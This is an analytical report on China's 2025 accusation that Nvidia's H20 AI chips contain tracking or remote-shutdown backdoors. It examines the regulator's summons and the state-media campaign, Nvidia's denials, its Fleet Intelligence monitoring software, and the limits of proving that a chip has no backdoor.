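Its first suggestion was a shutdown circuit in the H20's power-management module, which regulates the electricity reaching the processor. The circuit could cut the power or push the voltage to an unstable level after a set running time, or when the temperature or voltage reached a certain value. A manufacturer could build this, and the power supply is a sensible place for a hidden switch because no chip can work without power.

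But a circuit with a preset timer would stop the chip without anyone sending a command, so it is not a remote shutdown in the ordinary sense. The account wrote that the design would not rely on external conditions, and gave the example of a chip that stops after 500 hours, just under 21 days of continuous use. Many of the H20s sold before the April 2025 licence requirement must have run for longer than that by August. If Nvidia had set a 500-hour timer in every H20, the failures would have been obvious. A timer set for several years would be much harder to rule out this way.

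The account also suggested changing the firmware that starts the chip to check its location or authorisation before allowing normal operation. Nvidia could do this too, since it signs the firmware. An authorisation check would resemble the licensing scheme described by O'Gara and colleagues. A location check makes less sense for the H20, because Nvidia made it mainly for China and a rule against running there would have stopped most of the chips from working. The firmware would also need a trustworthy way to determine the chip's location, such as a connection to landmark servers.

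Yuyuan Tantian argued that the H20 was a convenient target because nearly all the chips went to China, so disabling them would cause no "collateral damage" elsewhere. This is a reasonable point about motive, since an American agency that wanted to disable Chinese AI chips would probably find a China-only model easier to target than one sold worldwide. But it isn't evidence that any agency targeted the H20.

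The strongest technical argument concerned CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for programming its chips. The account claimed that more than four million developers use CUDA. They install updates to get new features, and the account warned that a driver update could carry instructions that activate a backdoor. A driver is the program through which the operating system controls a device, and it usually has extensive access to the computer. A malicious driver could report the server's internet address or stop the chip from working.

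The same is true of drivers from any company, including Chinese ones. Owners can also test an update on an isolated machine, watch its network traffic and delay installing it, although this might not reveal a function designed to stay dormant. The account's examples included recording keystrokes and capturing screens, but the servers that hold H20s usually have no keyboard or screen attached.

As evidence, Yuyuan Tantian cited unnamed professionals and an expert from the Chinese cybersecurity company Qianxin. The expert said a hardware backdoor would be relatively easy, though costly, to add during production, and that software or a combination of the two would be more flexible. These were judgements about what a manufacturer could do. The account included no test of an H20, photograph of a suspicious circuit, piece of firmware or record of unexplained network traffic.

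The account also relied on a report about on-chip governance from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The account said CNAS had found that AI chips from Nvidia and others already had many of the functions this would need, including some that nobody had activated. The Hopper features are consistent with that finding. But CNAS was recommending a policy, while the account presented on-chip governance as a mechanism that the United States had "systematically designed". The account also called the existing functions backdoors, although a publicly documented key or signature check is not hidden.

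The account accurately described tracking by landmark servers, and its broader worry about depending on a foreign supplier's software was reasonable. But it concluded that the H20 was "not a secure chip for China" without giving any evidence about the H20 itself.

### What Lava found through monitoring software

In October 2026, Lava, an Israeli company, showed that outsiders can learn a good deal about AI chips in China without any tracking function. It searched the internet for copies of DCGM Exporter, a program that data-centre operators use to monitor their Nvidia chips. The program publishes measurements at a web address so that other monitoring software can collect them, according to NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter* documentation.

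The measurements include temperature, memory use and power consumption, along with each chip's exact model and a unique identifier. Operators are supposed to keep the address private. In four scans between March and May 2026, Lava found more than 2,000 servers that had left it open to anyone, with no password required, according to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026). Together they listed more than 12,000 chips, including 5,274 in the United States and 1,967 in China.

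On 22 October Lava published a closer look at China. It had found 32 Nvidia B300s, powerful Blackwell chips that need an American export licence, on servers with apparently Chinese internet addresses. The Vanguard USA reported that they were among 4,724 Nvidia chips at such addresses. That is more than double the earlier count for China, so the two figures evidently come from different counts and should not be combined.

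Lava cautioned that a database that matches internet addresses to places "is not definitive", because a proxy, VPN or tunnel can make a machine in another country appear to be in China. It also said the finding did not establish that anyone had broken export rules. Other reports linked the addresses to the state-owned carrier China Telecom, which Lava had not named. The Tom's Hardware headline, *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, went further than Lava's evidence supported, although the article acknowledged that Lava could not say where the chips physically were. Nvidia did not dispute the finding but called smuggling "a nonfactor".

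Ping-based location verification could have resolved some of this uncertainty. If a landmark server in Shenzhen received a signed reply within 2 milliseconds, the chip could be no more than 300 km away, whatever its internet address suggested. Lava had identifiers that the servers reported about themselves, with no signature from the chip and no timing. Its method was therefore much less reliable than the one American legislators wanted, but it still identified export-controlled models on networks that appeared to be Chinese.

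Lava also found a software vulnerability in the monitoring program. About a quarter of the exposed servers offered a diagnostic function that an attacker could overload remotely, which would crash the program and might slow AI work on the same machine. The flaw did not provide a command to disable the chip, and nothing in the reports suggests that Nvidia put it there on purpose. Nvidia published a security notice in July 2026 and fixed the flaw in a new version.

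These findings show that a Chinese operator could reveal its chips to foreigners by leaving ordinary software open to the internet. They do not support the claim that the H20 contained a backdoor, because they concern an optional program and came more than a year after the summons. Operators can prevent this exposure without Nvidia's help. Help Net Security reported Lava's advice to keep the program on a private network and limit who can connect to it.

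## The summons, the press campaign and the guidance to buyers

### What the CAC alleged and demanded

The CAC announced the summons in a statement of a few sentences. It said that "serious security issues" in Nvidia's computing chips had recently come to light, cited the American lawmakers and experts, and named three Chinese laws. It required Nvidia to explain the security risks from vulnerabilities and backdoors in the H20s sold to China and to submit supporting documents.

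The CAC presented the "serious security issues" as established fact, without saying what they were or who had found them. The next day, China Daily, a state-run English-language newspaper, wrote more cautiously that the chips "have been alleged to pose serious security risks". The article appears in CTILS's *Experts: China shows zero tolerance for chip backdoor risks in Nvidia probe* (2025).

News outlets also disagreed about how much the CAC had claimed. Reuters reported that the regulator asked Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had any backdoor risks. TRT World (2025) quoted a translation in which the CAC wanted Nvidia to explain the "backdoor security risks" associated with the chip, which implies that the risks were already known. Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) reported that the CAC had asserted that the H20 has a backdoor vulnerability because of built-in tracking and shutdown technologies.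 According to *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI website, the CAC had information from American experts that the H20 itself could be shut down remotely.

Caixin's reading is stronger than the translated text supports. The CAC alleged only a risk. If Nvidia had the technology to disable its chips, and an American law might soon require the company to use it, a Chinese regulator could call that a backdoor risk even if no H20 in the country contained a backdoor. But many readers would have taken the CAC's statement to mean that it had found evidence of one.

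There is some evidence that the CAC was thinking mainly about the future. George Chen, who writes for clients of the consultancy The Asia Group, spoke to unnamed people close to the regulator. They said the CAC wanted to show concern that the United States might one day disable Nvidia's chips remotely, and to warn Nvidia and other American chip firms (Chen 2025, *For Nvidia*). This account is second-hand and its sources are anonymous, but it would explain why the CAC cited a proposed law and gave no technical details.

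The CAC also gave no instructions to companies that already owned H20s, such as to disconnect or inspect the chips. If it had found an exploitable flaw, it would have had good reason to tell them which firmware was affected and how to protect themselves. It did not ban further sales by Nvidia, set a public deadline for the company's answer or promise to publish that answer.

### The summons in law

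A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law. Chen pointed out that the authorities summoned Walmart in March 2025 and took no further action. He thought the CAC might simply have questions for Nvidia, and perhaps suggestions.

The CAC cited the three laws without naming particular articles, but Geopolitechs identified the provisions that allow a regulator to summon a company:

- Article 56 of the Cybersecurity Law applies when authorities at the provincial level or above discover a significant security risk in a network, or when a security incident occurs. They may summon the legal representative of the network's operator, or the person mainly responsible for it.
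- Article 44 of the Data Security Law applies when authorities discover a significant risk in the way someone is processing data. They may summon the organisations or individuals concerned and require them to correct the problem.
- Article 64 of the Personal Information Protection Law applies when authorities discover a significant risk in the processing of personal information, or when an incident occurs. They may summon the processor's representative, or require the processor to hire a professional body to audit its compliance.

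All three articles allow a summons once the authorities have discovered a significant risk, and two also allow one after an incident. By citing these laws, the CAC implied that it had discovered something. However, none of the articles requires the regulator to publish what it found or to show the company the evidence before the meeting.

The articles also do not fit a chip supplier well. Nvidia makes the H20, but Chinese companies such as Tencent run the networks that contain it and process the data. Selling the chip does not obviously make Nvidia a "network operator" or a processor of personal information. Article 60 of the Cybersecurity Law fits better because it covers companies that fail to deal with security flaws in their own products.

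The audit in Article 64 would have been the most useful of these powers, if it applied to Nvidia at all, because a professional body could have examined the company's practices and the CAC would not have had to rely only on Nvidia's word. The CAC did not say that it had asked for an audit.

The possible fines were small for Nvidia. Geopolitechs put the maximum at 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for a company and 100,000 yuan for an individual, as the law stood in July 2025. The company maximum equalled about two minutes of Nvidia's H20 sales in early 2025. Under Article 60, a company that doesn't promptly fix a flaw, or doesn't report it to users and the authorities, first receives a warning and an order to correct the failure. The authorities impose a fine only if the company refuses or if the failure causes harm.

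Geopolitechs thought the bigger danger was that the summons would lead to a cybersecurity review, a separate procedure that can cut a product off from a whole class of customers. Some companies have to apply for a review themselves. For example, an online platform that holds the personal information of more than a million users must do so before listing its shares abroad.

The government can also start a review. Thirteen ministries and other agencies, including the Ministry of Public Security and the Ministry of State Security, belong to the review system. If one of them believes a product affects or may affect national security, the Cybersecurity Review Office can ask the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a senior Communist Party body, for approval to open a review. If the product fails, operators of critical information infrastructure can no longer buy it. Geopolitechs describes these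 operators as mainly government agencies and state-owned enterprises.

### The Micron and Intel precedents

China had already used this procedure against an American chip company. On 31 March 2023 the CAC announced a cybersecurity review of the memory chip maker Micron. It said the review was meant to protect the supply chain of critical information infrastructure and prevent hidden product problems from causing security risks. On 21 May the CAC ruled that Micron had failed the review.

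Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products from their supply chains. Companies the rule didn't cover also became very cautious about dealing with Micron. Geopolitechs reports that Micron's revenue in China fell significantly, and that Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, and Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, raised the matter with the Chinese government.

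The Micron review was harsher than anything the CAC announced against Nvidia, but more orderly. The CAC announced both the start of the review and its result, and the ruling applied to a defined group of buyers, so a private company that operated no critical infrastructure could tell that the ban did not cover it.

The other precedent is Intel. In 2024 the Cyber Security Association of China, an officially backed industry group, called for a comprehensive review of Intel's products. China Daily says the association cited recurring security vulnerabilities and high failure rates. According to Geopolitechs, the government had taken no substantial action against Intel by the time the CAC summoned Nvidia.

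On 31 July, Nvidia's position was somewhere between Intel's and Micron's. The CAC, a government regulator, had accused Nvidia, whereas only an association had accused Intel. But the CAC had not announced a review of Nvidia, as it had of Micron, and Chinese officials had not publicly used the words "cybersecurity review". Geopolitechs wrote that Nvidia still had a decent chance of satisfying the regulator, partly because trade relations between China and the United States had recently improved. It added that the chance of a review would remain high if Nvidia failed to satisfy the regulator and the United States kept pushing for location checks.

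### The press campaign

The public warnings began before the summons, on 21 July, when the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, posted an article on its official account on WeChat, the country's most popular messaging app. The article warned that makers of some foreign chips, smart devices and software might have deliberately built in backdoors during design or manufacture. A manufacturer could then use a special signal to turn on a camera or microphone, or to make the device collect data and send it back.

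The ministry suggested that people in key confidential positions use Chinese chips and operating systems. It also recommended ordinary precautions, such as installing updates regularly, checking device logs and watching for unusual network traffic.

As a government ministry and a member of the cybersecurity review system, the Ministry of State Security had far more formal authority than any of the media outlets that followed. But the passages that Geopolitechs translated warn about foreign technology in general, and the cameras and microphones they mention have little to do with a data-centre chip. Geopolitechs links the warning to American proposals for location checks. The warning came out two days before the White House's AI Action Plan, so it cannot have been a response to that plan, but the ministry could have had the Chip Security Act in mind. The warning also came about a week after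 Washington agreed to let H20 sales resume.

On 1 August, the day after the summons, a commentary asked, "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" It argued that foreign companies must obey Chinese law and treat security as a basic requirement, and that Nvidia had to produce "convincing security proofs" to ease Chinese users' worries and regain the market's trust. This was a tougher demand than that of the CAC, which had asked for an explanation and supporting documents without saying what would satisfy it.

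China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, found that the commentary ran with a video on a WeChat account called "People's Daily Commentary". It did not appear in the printed edition of People's Daily, the Communist Party's official newspaper, though many news outlets reported that it came from the paper.

The difference matters because Chinese officials and businesses read the printed paper for signs of what the leadership thinks. It has at most 20 pages, some of them advertising, and its editors choose commentaries carefully. When a piece expresses the leadership's settled view, the paper attributes it to "a People's Daily commentator". The Nvidia piece carried the name of Meng Fanzhe, an editor on the paper's commentary page, who signed off as "Your Party newspaper commentary guy" and invited readers to leave comments.

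David Bandurski, director of the China Media Project, concluded that the commentary was an attempt to make Nvidia uncomfortable and did not carry the leadership's formal authority. He compared it to the attacks that often appear in Global Times, a more combative newspaper from the same group. Hu Xijin, a former editor-in-chief of Global Times, promoted the piece as a "Party newspaper blockbuster commentary", which made it sound more authoritative without claiming that it had run in People's Daily.

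Bandurski's evidence about where the piece appeared is strong. His suggestion that senior people pushed Meng forward is a guess, but it is plausible because an editor at a Party newspaper is unlikely to attack a major foreign company on the paper's official account without approval.

He also suggested that perhaps every outlet had missed the distinction, which isn't quite fair. Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust* first attributed the commentary to People's Daily, but then noted that it was on the paper's social media account. In its 10 August report on Yuyuan Tantian's article, Reuters attributed the commentary to People's Daily without mentioning the account. Foreign coverage therefore made the commentary seem more official than it was, which probably added to the pressure on Nvidia.

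China Daily's article of 1 August quoted two Chinese commentators. Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, said a backdoor would be Nvidia's "self-dug grave", because customers around the world might abandon its chips. Xiang Ligang, who heads a telecoms industry association, said tracking functions were technically possible but adding them would severely damage Nvidia's business.

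Both men qualified their remarks with "if". They also gave, perhaps unintentionally, a good reason to doubt the accusation, since a company with so much to lose would be reluctant to put a backdoor in its products. That reason is weaker if a government could force it to. The newspaper nevertheless said in its headline that China was showing "zero tolerance" for backdoor risks.

The CCTV-affiliated account Yuyuan Tantian followed on Sunday 10 August with its article on backdoors. The account also complained that the H20 was neither technologically advanced nor environmentally friendly.

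The environmental complaint had some official basis. *China Urges Firms Avoid Nvidia H20 Chips* (2025), a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives, says Chinese officials had introduced energy-efficiency standards that the H20 does not meet. But neither efficiency nor speed has any bearing on whether the chip has a backdoor, and Chinese companies knew about the H20's reduced speed when they ordered it.

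The article's appeal to "consumers" was also odd, because the H20's main customers were companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. CCTV's affiliate had no legal power over what these companies bought, but their purchasing managers would have had to consider whether the article reflected the views of officials who did.

The Ministry of State Security, the People's Daily account and Yuyuan Tantian all answer to the Chinese state or the Communist Party, and all three published within three weeks. Someone may have planned the campaign, but state outlets also tend to follow a regulator's lead without being told to. None of the three added evidence about the H20. By the second week of August, Chinese companies had seen several official or semi-official warnings that relied on the same unproven claim.

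### The guidance to buyers

Some of the pressure on buyers was private. On 12 August, Bloomberg reported that the authorities had sent notices to a range of Chinese firms over the previous few weeks, discouraging them from using the H20. It based the report on interviews with more than half a dozen unnamed people familiar with Beijing's discussions. The CAC and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology did not respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment. Reuters could not immediately confirm the report, according to Business Day's *China warns local firms on Nvidia's H20 chips after backdoor claims* (2025).

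The notices most strongly discouraged using H20s for government and national-security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies. A private cloud company therefore had reason not to use them on a government contract. Bloomberg's sources said the notices were not an outright ban. Bloomberg compared them to earlier restrictions on Tesla cars and Apple iPhones, which China kept out of certain institutions and locations over security concerns but still allowed the public to buy.

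One person with direct knowledge of the discussions said officials might extend the tougher guidance to more uses. Those talks were at an early stage.

In some of the letters, officials asked companies why they were buying H20s when they could choose Chinese chips, whether they needed the H20s, and whether they had found any security problems in Nvidia's hardware.

Companies that ran H20s every day were well placed to notice unexplained traffic or shutdowns, so it was sensible for the CAC to ask them about security problems. But it would have had less need to ask if it had already found a backdoor. The most natural explanation is that officials were still looking for evidence, though they may also have wanted to know how much the companies had discovered. None of the reports includes the companies' answers.

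Officials also summoned buyers, including Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, according to a Reuters report from the same day, carried by Deccan Chronicle as *China Cautions Tech Firms Over Nvidia H20 AI Chip Purchases*. The CAC and other agencies also met Baidu and some smaller technology firms. Reuters' three unnamed sources said officials had asked these companies to justify their purchases but had not ordered them to stop.

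Only one of the sources described a concern separate from backdoors. Nvidia had asked Chinese customers for documents that the US government would review, and officials worried that these could contain sensitive information, including data about the customers' own clients. This concern was easier to justify than the accusation against the H20, because the customers would be handing over the information themselves and the chip wouldn't need a hidden function. The same concern would apply to any American export licence that requires detailed information about the buyer.

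The Information's *China Demands Companies to Halt Nvidia Chip Orders Over Security Concerns*, citing three people briefed on the matter, reported that the CAC had ordered companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to suspend purchases of Nvidia chips. According to Reuters' summary of that report, the CAC gave the order at a meeting with more than a dozen technology firms.

Later in August, the Financial Times reported that two agencies had issued informal notices, according to Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*. The CAC told the largest technology companies to stop placing new orders for the H20 until the government finished a national security review. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, asked technology companies not to buy any Nvidia chips.

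On 4 September, Reuters was still reporting that companies had received no order to stop buying, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Chinese firms still want Nvidia chips despite government pressure not to buy* (2025).

| Report | Authority | Reported message to companies | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor Perspectives (Bloomberg), 12 August | Not specified | Avoid the H20, above all for government and security work | More than six unnamed people |
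| Deccan Chronicle (Reuters), 12 August | CAC and other agencies | Explain your purchases; no order to stop | Three unnamed people |
| The Information, August | CAC | Suspend purchases of Nvidia chips | Three unnamed people |
| Engadget (Financial Times), late August | CAC | Place no new H20 orders until a security review ends | Financial Times report |
| Engadget (Financial Times), late August | NDRC | Buy no Nvidia chips | Financial Times report |
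| BNN Bloomberg (Reuters), 4 September | Not specified | No order to stop | Unnamed people |

Reuters and The Information both described what the authorities had told ByteDance and Tencent, but they disagreed about whether it was an order. Different agencies may have given different messages, as the Financial Times report suggests. An official may also have "asked" a company to pause its chip orders, which one employee took as a request and another as a command. The Standard's later article, *Chinese regulators block ByteDance from using Nvidia chips, The Information reports*, says that in August regulators "asked" firms to halt new orders.

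A later case suggests that the H20 guidance fell short of a full ban. In September the CAC told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to end their tests and orders of the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for China. The Standard's *Nvidia CEO Huang caught between US, China's larger agendas* (2025) reports that the Financial Times, citing three people, described this instruction as stronger than the earlier H20 guidance. Regulators most likely pressed companies hard in August to hold back new H20 orders but left some room for purchases that a company could justify.

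An informal notice can be effective without being a ban. Engadget reports that companies had to obey the CAC's notice because they could face substantial fines. The penalties that Geopolitechs identified were small and applied to a supplier that failed to deal with its own security flaws, so any large fine on a buyer would have to come from another rule. Large Chinese technology companies also depend on regulators for many other decisions, so few would want to ignore the CAC.

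Shares in Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips, rose by their daily limit of 20% on news of the guidance. The chip manufacturer SMIC gained 5%.

Nvidia answered that the H20 was "not a military product or for government infrastructure", and that China had never relied on American chips for government operations. With this answer, Nvidia addressed the strictest part of the guidance and more or less accepted that the Chinese government would not be a customer. The answer was less useful to a company such as Tencent, which wanted the chips for commercial work and still had to explain why it wasn't buying Chinese ones.

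It is also hard to say how much of this pressure came from the backdoor accusation. Bloomberg reported in September 2024, long before the CAC made its claims, that officials were urging companies to choose Chinese chips over the H20. Some of the notices in Bloomberg's August report may also have gone out before the summons, since its sources dated them only to "the past few weeks". One of those sources said Beijing's push also affected AI chips from AMD, which the CAC had not accused of anything, though it was unclear whether any letter named AMD's MI308.

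Officials already preferred domestic chips and were pressing buyers to choose them. The accusation added a security reason, and it gave companies a reason to worry about being seen to ignore officials. The resulting guidance was strictest for government and security work, much of which a failed cybersecurity review would also have closed to Nvidia. The guidance also reached private companies, and the CAC did not have to announce a review or defend its result.

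### Whether the CAC reached a conclusion

As of late 2026, the CAC does not appear to have published any finding about the H20, either confirming a backdoor or clearing the chip. There is no public sign that it opened a formal cybersecurity review of the chip or told Nvidia the matter was closed.

The Financial Times report complicates this slightly, because an instruction to wait for the end of a national security review implies that one was under way. The authorities may have opened a formal review in secret, but that would have departed from the CAC's practice with Micron, when it announced the review at the start and published the result. The phrase could also refer to the questions the CAC had already put to Nvidia, or to an internal study with no fixed procedure.

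The market regulator's antimonopoly finding against Nvidia in September 2025 did not settle the question of backdoors.

If the Financial Times was right, the CAC had told buyers to wait for a review that had no public start date, timetable or criteria, so they could not plan when to order again. The CAC had also published no finding that Nvidia could rebut.

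## Nvidia's denials and what could prove them

Nvidia denied the CAC's accusation several times between July and December 2025, and its wording changed each time. The accusation covered tracking and remote shutdown, and Nvidia generally denied remote shutdown more clearly than tracking.

### What each denial ruled out

On 31 July, the day of the summons, Nvidia said that its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them. The denial covers a hidden command for switching off an H20 and a hidden login for reading its data. It doesn't clearly cover a chip that reports its own location, because nobody has to access the chip to receive the report. It might also not cover a preset timer, which needs no remote access.

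David Reber, the company's chief security officer, went further on 5 August in Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He wrote that Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units), which include the H20, "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". This also rules out a kill switch that Nvidia discloses to customers. Reber added that there was no spyware, which would cover secret location reports, and promised that there never would be. He didn't discuss location tracking directly, but came closest when he mentioned "find my phone", a smartphone feature he considered acceptable because users control it.

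About a week later, Reuters reported that American investigators had hidden trackers in shipments of AI servers. Nvidia responded, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products," which Windows Central used as its headline. The denial covers only secret trackers that Nvidia itself installs, not a tracking function that it discloses or a device that someone else adds to a server.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters in Taipei on 22 August that the H20 had no security backdoors and never had. He said he hoped Nvidia's response to the Chinese government would be sufficient. His denial covered the H20s already in China, but he offered no new technical evidence.

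Nvidia gave its most specific denial in December, when it announced monitoring software for data centres. It said that its GPUs do not have "hardware tracking technology", a denial that covers any tracking circuit, whether disclosed or secret. It also said that no feature in its GPUs lets the company or a remote actor disable them, according to *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Free Malaysia Today. Software could still track the chips, and the new product was capable of doing so.

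Nvidia could only vouch for what it knew, so even a truthful denial could not rule out an accidental flaw that nobody had found, or a change that someone at a factory had made without telling the company.

### Reber's argument and the Clipper chip

Reber argued that any secret way into a chip is a vulnerability, whatever its maker intended, because hackers may find it too. When researchers discovered Spectre and Meltdown, two serious flaws in ordinary processors, governments and companies worked together to remove the risk. He thought it would be perverse to add a similar weakness on purpose. Engineers also try to layer protections so that no single failure exposes the whole system, whereas a kill switch is a single target that an attacker could use to disable everything.

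His historical example was the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency (NSA) developed and the Clinton administration introduced in 1993. It scrambled communications, but the government would have access to copies of the keys needed to unscramble them, an arrangement called key escrow.

The system soon failed, and the government dropped the project in 1996. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips* explains that a 1994 research paper found a weakness in how the chip authenticated the data the government needed. The check was only 16 bits long, so a user could try random data until some of it passed, which would take about 65,000 attempts on average, and then send encrypted messages that the government couldn't read. Manufacturers also didn't have to use the chip, and few besides AT&T did.

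Clipper supports only part of Reber's argument. Its flaw let users escape government access, but it didn't give criminals the keys to other people's messages. A better example is Dual EC, an NSA component that the security company RSA put in some of its products under a $10 million contract. CPO Magazine reports that malicious code found in firewalls in 2015 indicated that hackers, possibly backed by the Chinese government, had turned Dual EC into their own spying tool.

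The government had also announced Clipper's access function, although it kept the encryption algorithm secret. Clipper is therefore weak evidence about secret backdoors, but good evidence that buyers may refuse a chip even when they know who can get into it.

Reber wrote that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", and gave diagnostics, performance monitoring and bug reporting as examples of features Nvidia supports. He compared a chip with a hardwired kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

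### A post for Washington as well as Beijing

The post never mentions China, the CAC or the H20. Reber refers to the accusation only when he remarks that "some suspect" kill switches might already exist. He wrote far more about the "pundits and policymakers" who wanted to require them. He warned that kill switches would "fracture trust in U.S. technology" and harm American economic and security interests. He also called for hardware integrity to be nonpartisan, which only makes sense as an appeal to American politicians.

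In CPO Magazine's view, Reber was addressing American lawmakers at least as much as denying China's accusation. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches* also treated Reber's post as a reply to both governments and cited Representative Foster's proposals.

Nvidia told Chinese customers that nobody could switch off their chips, and it told Congress that it would oppose a law requiring an off switch. But its denials gave Chinese regulators very little technical evidence. Reber wrote that good product security requires "independent validation", but he didn't name anyone who had validated the H20.

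### The case that disclosed tracking is different

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* argues that Reber's objections don't apply to ping-based location verification. It says the software would not be a backdoor, because it would be documented and the chip's owner would control it. It also says the software would not be a kill switch, because the chip would keep working even after someone moved it to another country, and would not be spyware, because it would reveal the chip's location only to within about 50 miles and nothing about the models or data on it.

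The group also rejects the comparison with Clipper, which needed new hardware and was designed to read private communications. A location check could be added with a software update and would have no access to the customer's work.

On definitions, the group is right, and Reber's parking-brake comparison doesn't describe a function that only measures distance.

However, the group quotes Reber as writing that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", but leaves out the word "optional" at the start. Under the Chip Security Act, the exporter would have to ensure that some form of verification was in place, so the customer might have no real choice about running it. Reber's exception for optional features doesn't clearly cover a legally required location check.

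The group also says that location data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That is hard to reconcile with the bill as introduced, which allowed the Commerce Department to keep a record of chips and users. The group claims that the clause it quotes prohibits kill switches, but the clause, like the July 2025 draft, only does not require them.

A weaker version of Reber's point about vulnerabilities holds. A location check needs code that communicates with an outside server, and that code can contain mistakes. But the same is true of the monitoring software that Nvidia sends to customers.

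### Nvidia's monitoring software

Four months after Reber's post, Nvidia confirmed that it had built software that could indicate which country its chips were operating in, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. The product is now called Fleet Intelligence.

A customer installs a small program, called an agent, on its servers. The agent sends measurements to Nvidia's cloud, where the customer can see them on a dashboard. Nvidia's announcement said these included power use, temperature, memory bandwidth, software settings and errors. It presented the product as a maintenance tool and did not mention smuggling. It mentioned location only to say that customers could view their machines by site.

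According to Reuters, an Nvidia official said that the software would use the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers to give "a sense of the chip's location", about as well as other internet services can. That should usually be enough to tell distant countries apart, but would be much less reliable for neighbours such as Singapore and Malaysia.

The software would also give weaker evidence about an H20 than about a newer chip. Nvidia says the service works with Hopper chips but supports attestation only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin, so an operator could use it only to monitor an H20, which is a Hopper chip.

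The agent only reads data and can't change how a chip works. If Nvidia learned from the software that smugglers had taken its chips to China, it still couldn't switch them off, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out. Nvidia has published the agent's source code, so outside researchers can check whether it only reads data. The code doesn't show what happens in the chip's firmware, where Yuyuan Tantian suspected a backdoor.

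Reports from December 2025 disagree about whether the software was available. Jacobs wrote in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia had "rolled out" the platform, while Reuters reported that Nvidia had demonstrated the feature privately but not released it. Reuters was almost certainly right, because Nvidia said in its announcement that it "is developing" the software. Nvidia made it generally available in May 2026, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026).

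Jacobs also thought the software would do little against smuggling, since operators could decline to install it. In November 2026, however, Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, which brings preferred access to chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Tom's Hardware also reported that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software.

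On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. These companies would use Fleet Intelligence to verify their chips' identity and location for BIS audits, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. Nvidia said the software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

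Three days later, Huang told a Senate committee that Nvidia had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". The software was still disclosed and still couldn't disable anything, so Nvidia had not broken its promise about backdoors and kill switches. But for these customers it was no longer the "optional" feature Reber had defended. Anyone in Beijing who had suspected in 2025 that a maintenance tool would be used to enforce American export rules could now claim to have been right.

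### The Chinese response to the software

The CAC does not appear to have responded publicly to Fleet Intelligence. In December 2026, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported Huang's remark about smuggling without comment (*Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy*, 2026).

Chinese state media had been much harsher about the trackers hidden in shipments. In August 2025 the state news agency Xinhua wrote that they reflected the "instincts of a surveillance empire", according to Daily Sabah's *China calls US 'surveillance empire' over chip shipment trackers* (2025). Xinhua warned that customers would look elsewhere if they came to see American chips as "Trojan horses for surveillance". Xinhua was criticising devices that American investigators had secretly installed, so its commentary only roughly indicates how Beijing would judge software that customers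 install themselves.

### Why a vendor can't easily prove there is no backdoor

Tests could prove that the H20 has a backdoor by finding one, but they can't prove that it has none, because a careful designer would make the hidden function respond only to a secret trigger. The chip would behave normally until someone sent that trigger. A 128-bit trigger would have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a laboratory testing a billion a second would need about 10²² years to try them all.

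Nvidia also holds much of the evidence an inspector would want, including the chip's design files and firmware source code. A regulator who suspects the company of hiding something has little reason to trust documents the company has chosen. An inspector could still make a backdoor less likely, or less useful to whoever put it there.

Inspectors could search the driver and firmware source code for instructions that report a chip's location or stop it from working. They would then need to confirm that the chips in use run the same code by turning the source code into a binary, the machine-readable version of a program, and comparing it with the binary on a chip. The comparison works only if the manufacturer has a repeatable build, a process that produces exactly the same binary every time.

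An independent laboratory could instead take the firmware from chips bought on the open market and work out what it does. This is slower, but Nvidia couldn't choose which version the laboratory examines. Attestation could then extend the result to other chips with the same firmware, provided their hardware reports it accurately. Each firmware update would need a new audit.

To look for a hidden circuit, a laboratory can strip a chip layer by layer, photograph it under an electron microscope and compare the images with the design. This destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. If a fraction f of the chips contains the circuit, the chance that a random sample of n chips includes at least one of them is:

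1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A sample of 300 chips has about a 95% chance of including one with the circuit if one chip in a hundred has it, but only about a 3% chance if one in ten thousand does. But the CAC and Yuyuan Tantian were worried about the H20 model as a whole. If Nvidia had built the same circuit into every H20, examining a single chip would be enough, provided that the examiners recognised the circuit among billions of transistors. Comparing the chip with its design files would not reveal the circuit if the files also contained it.

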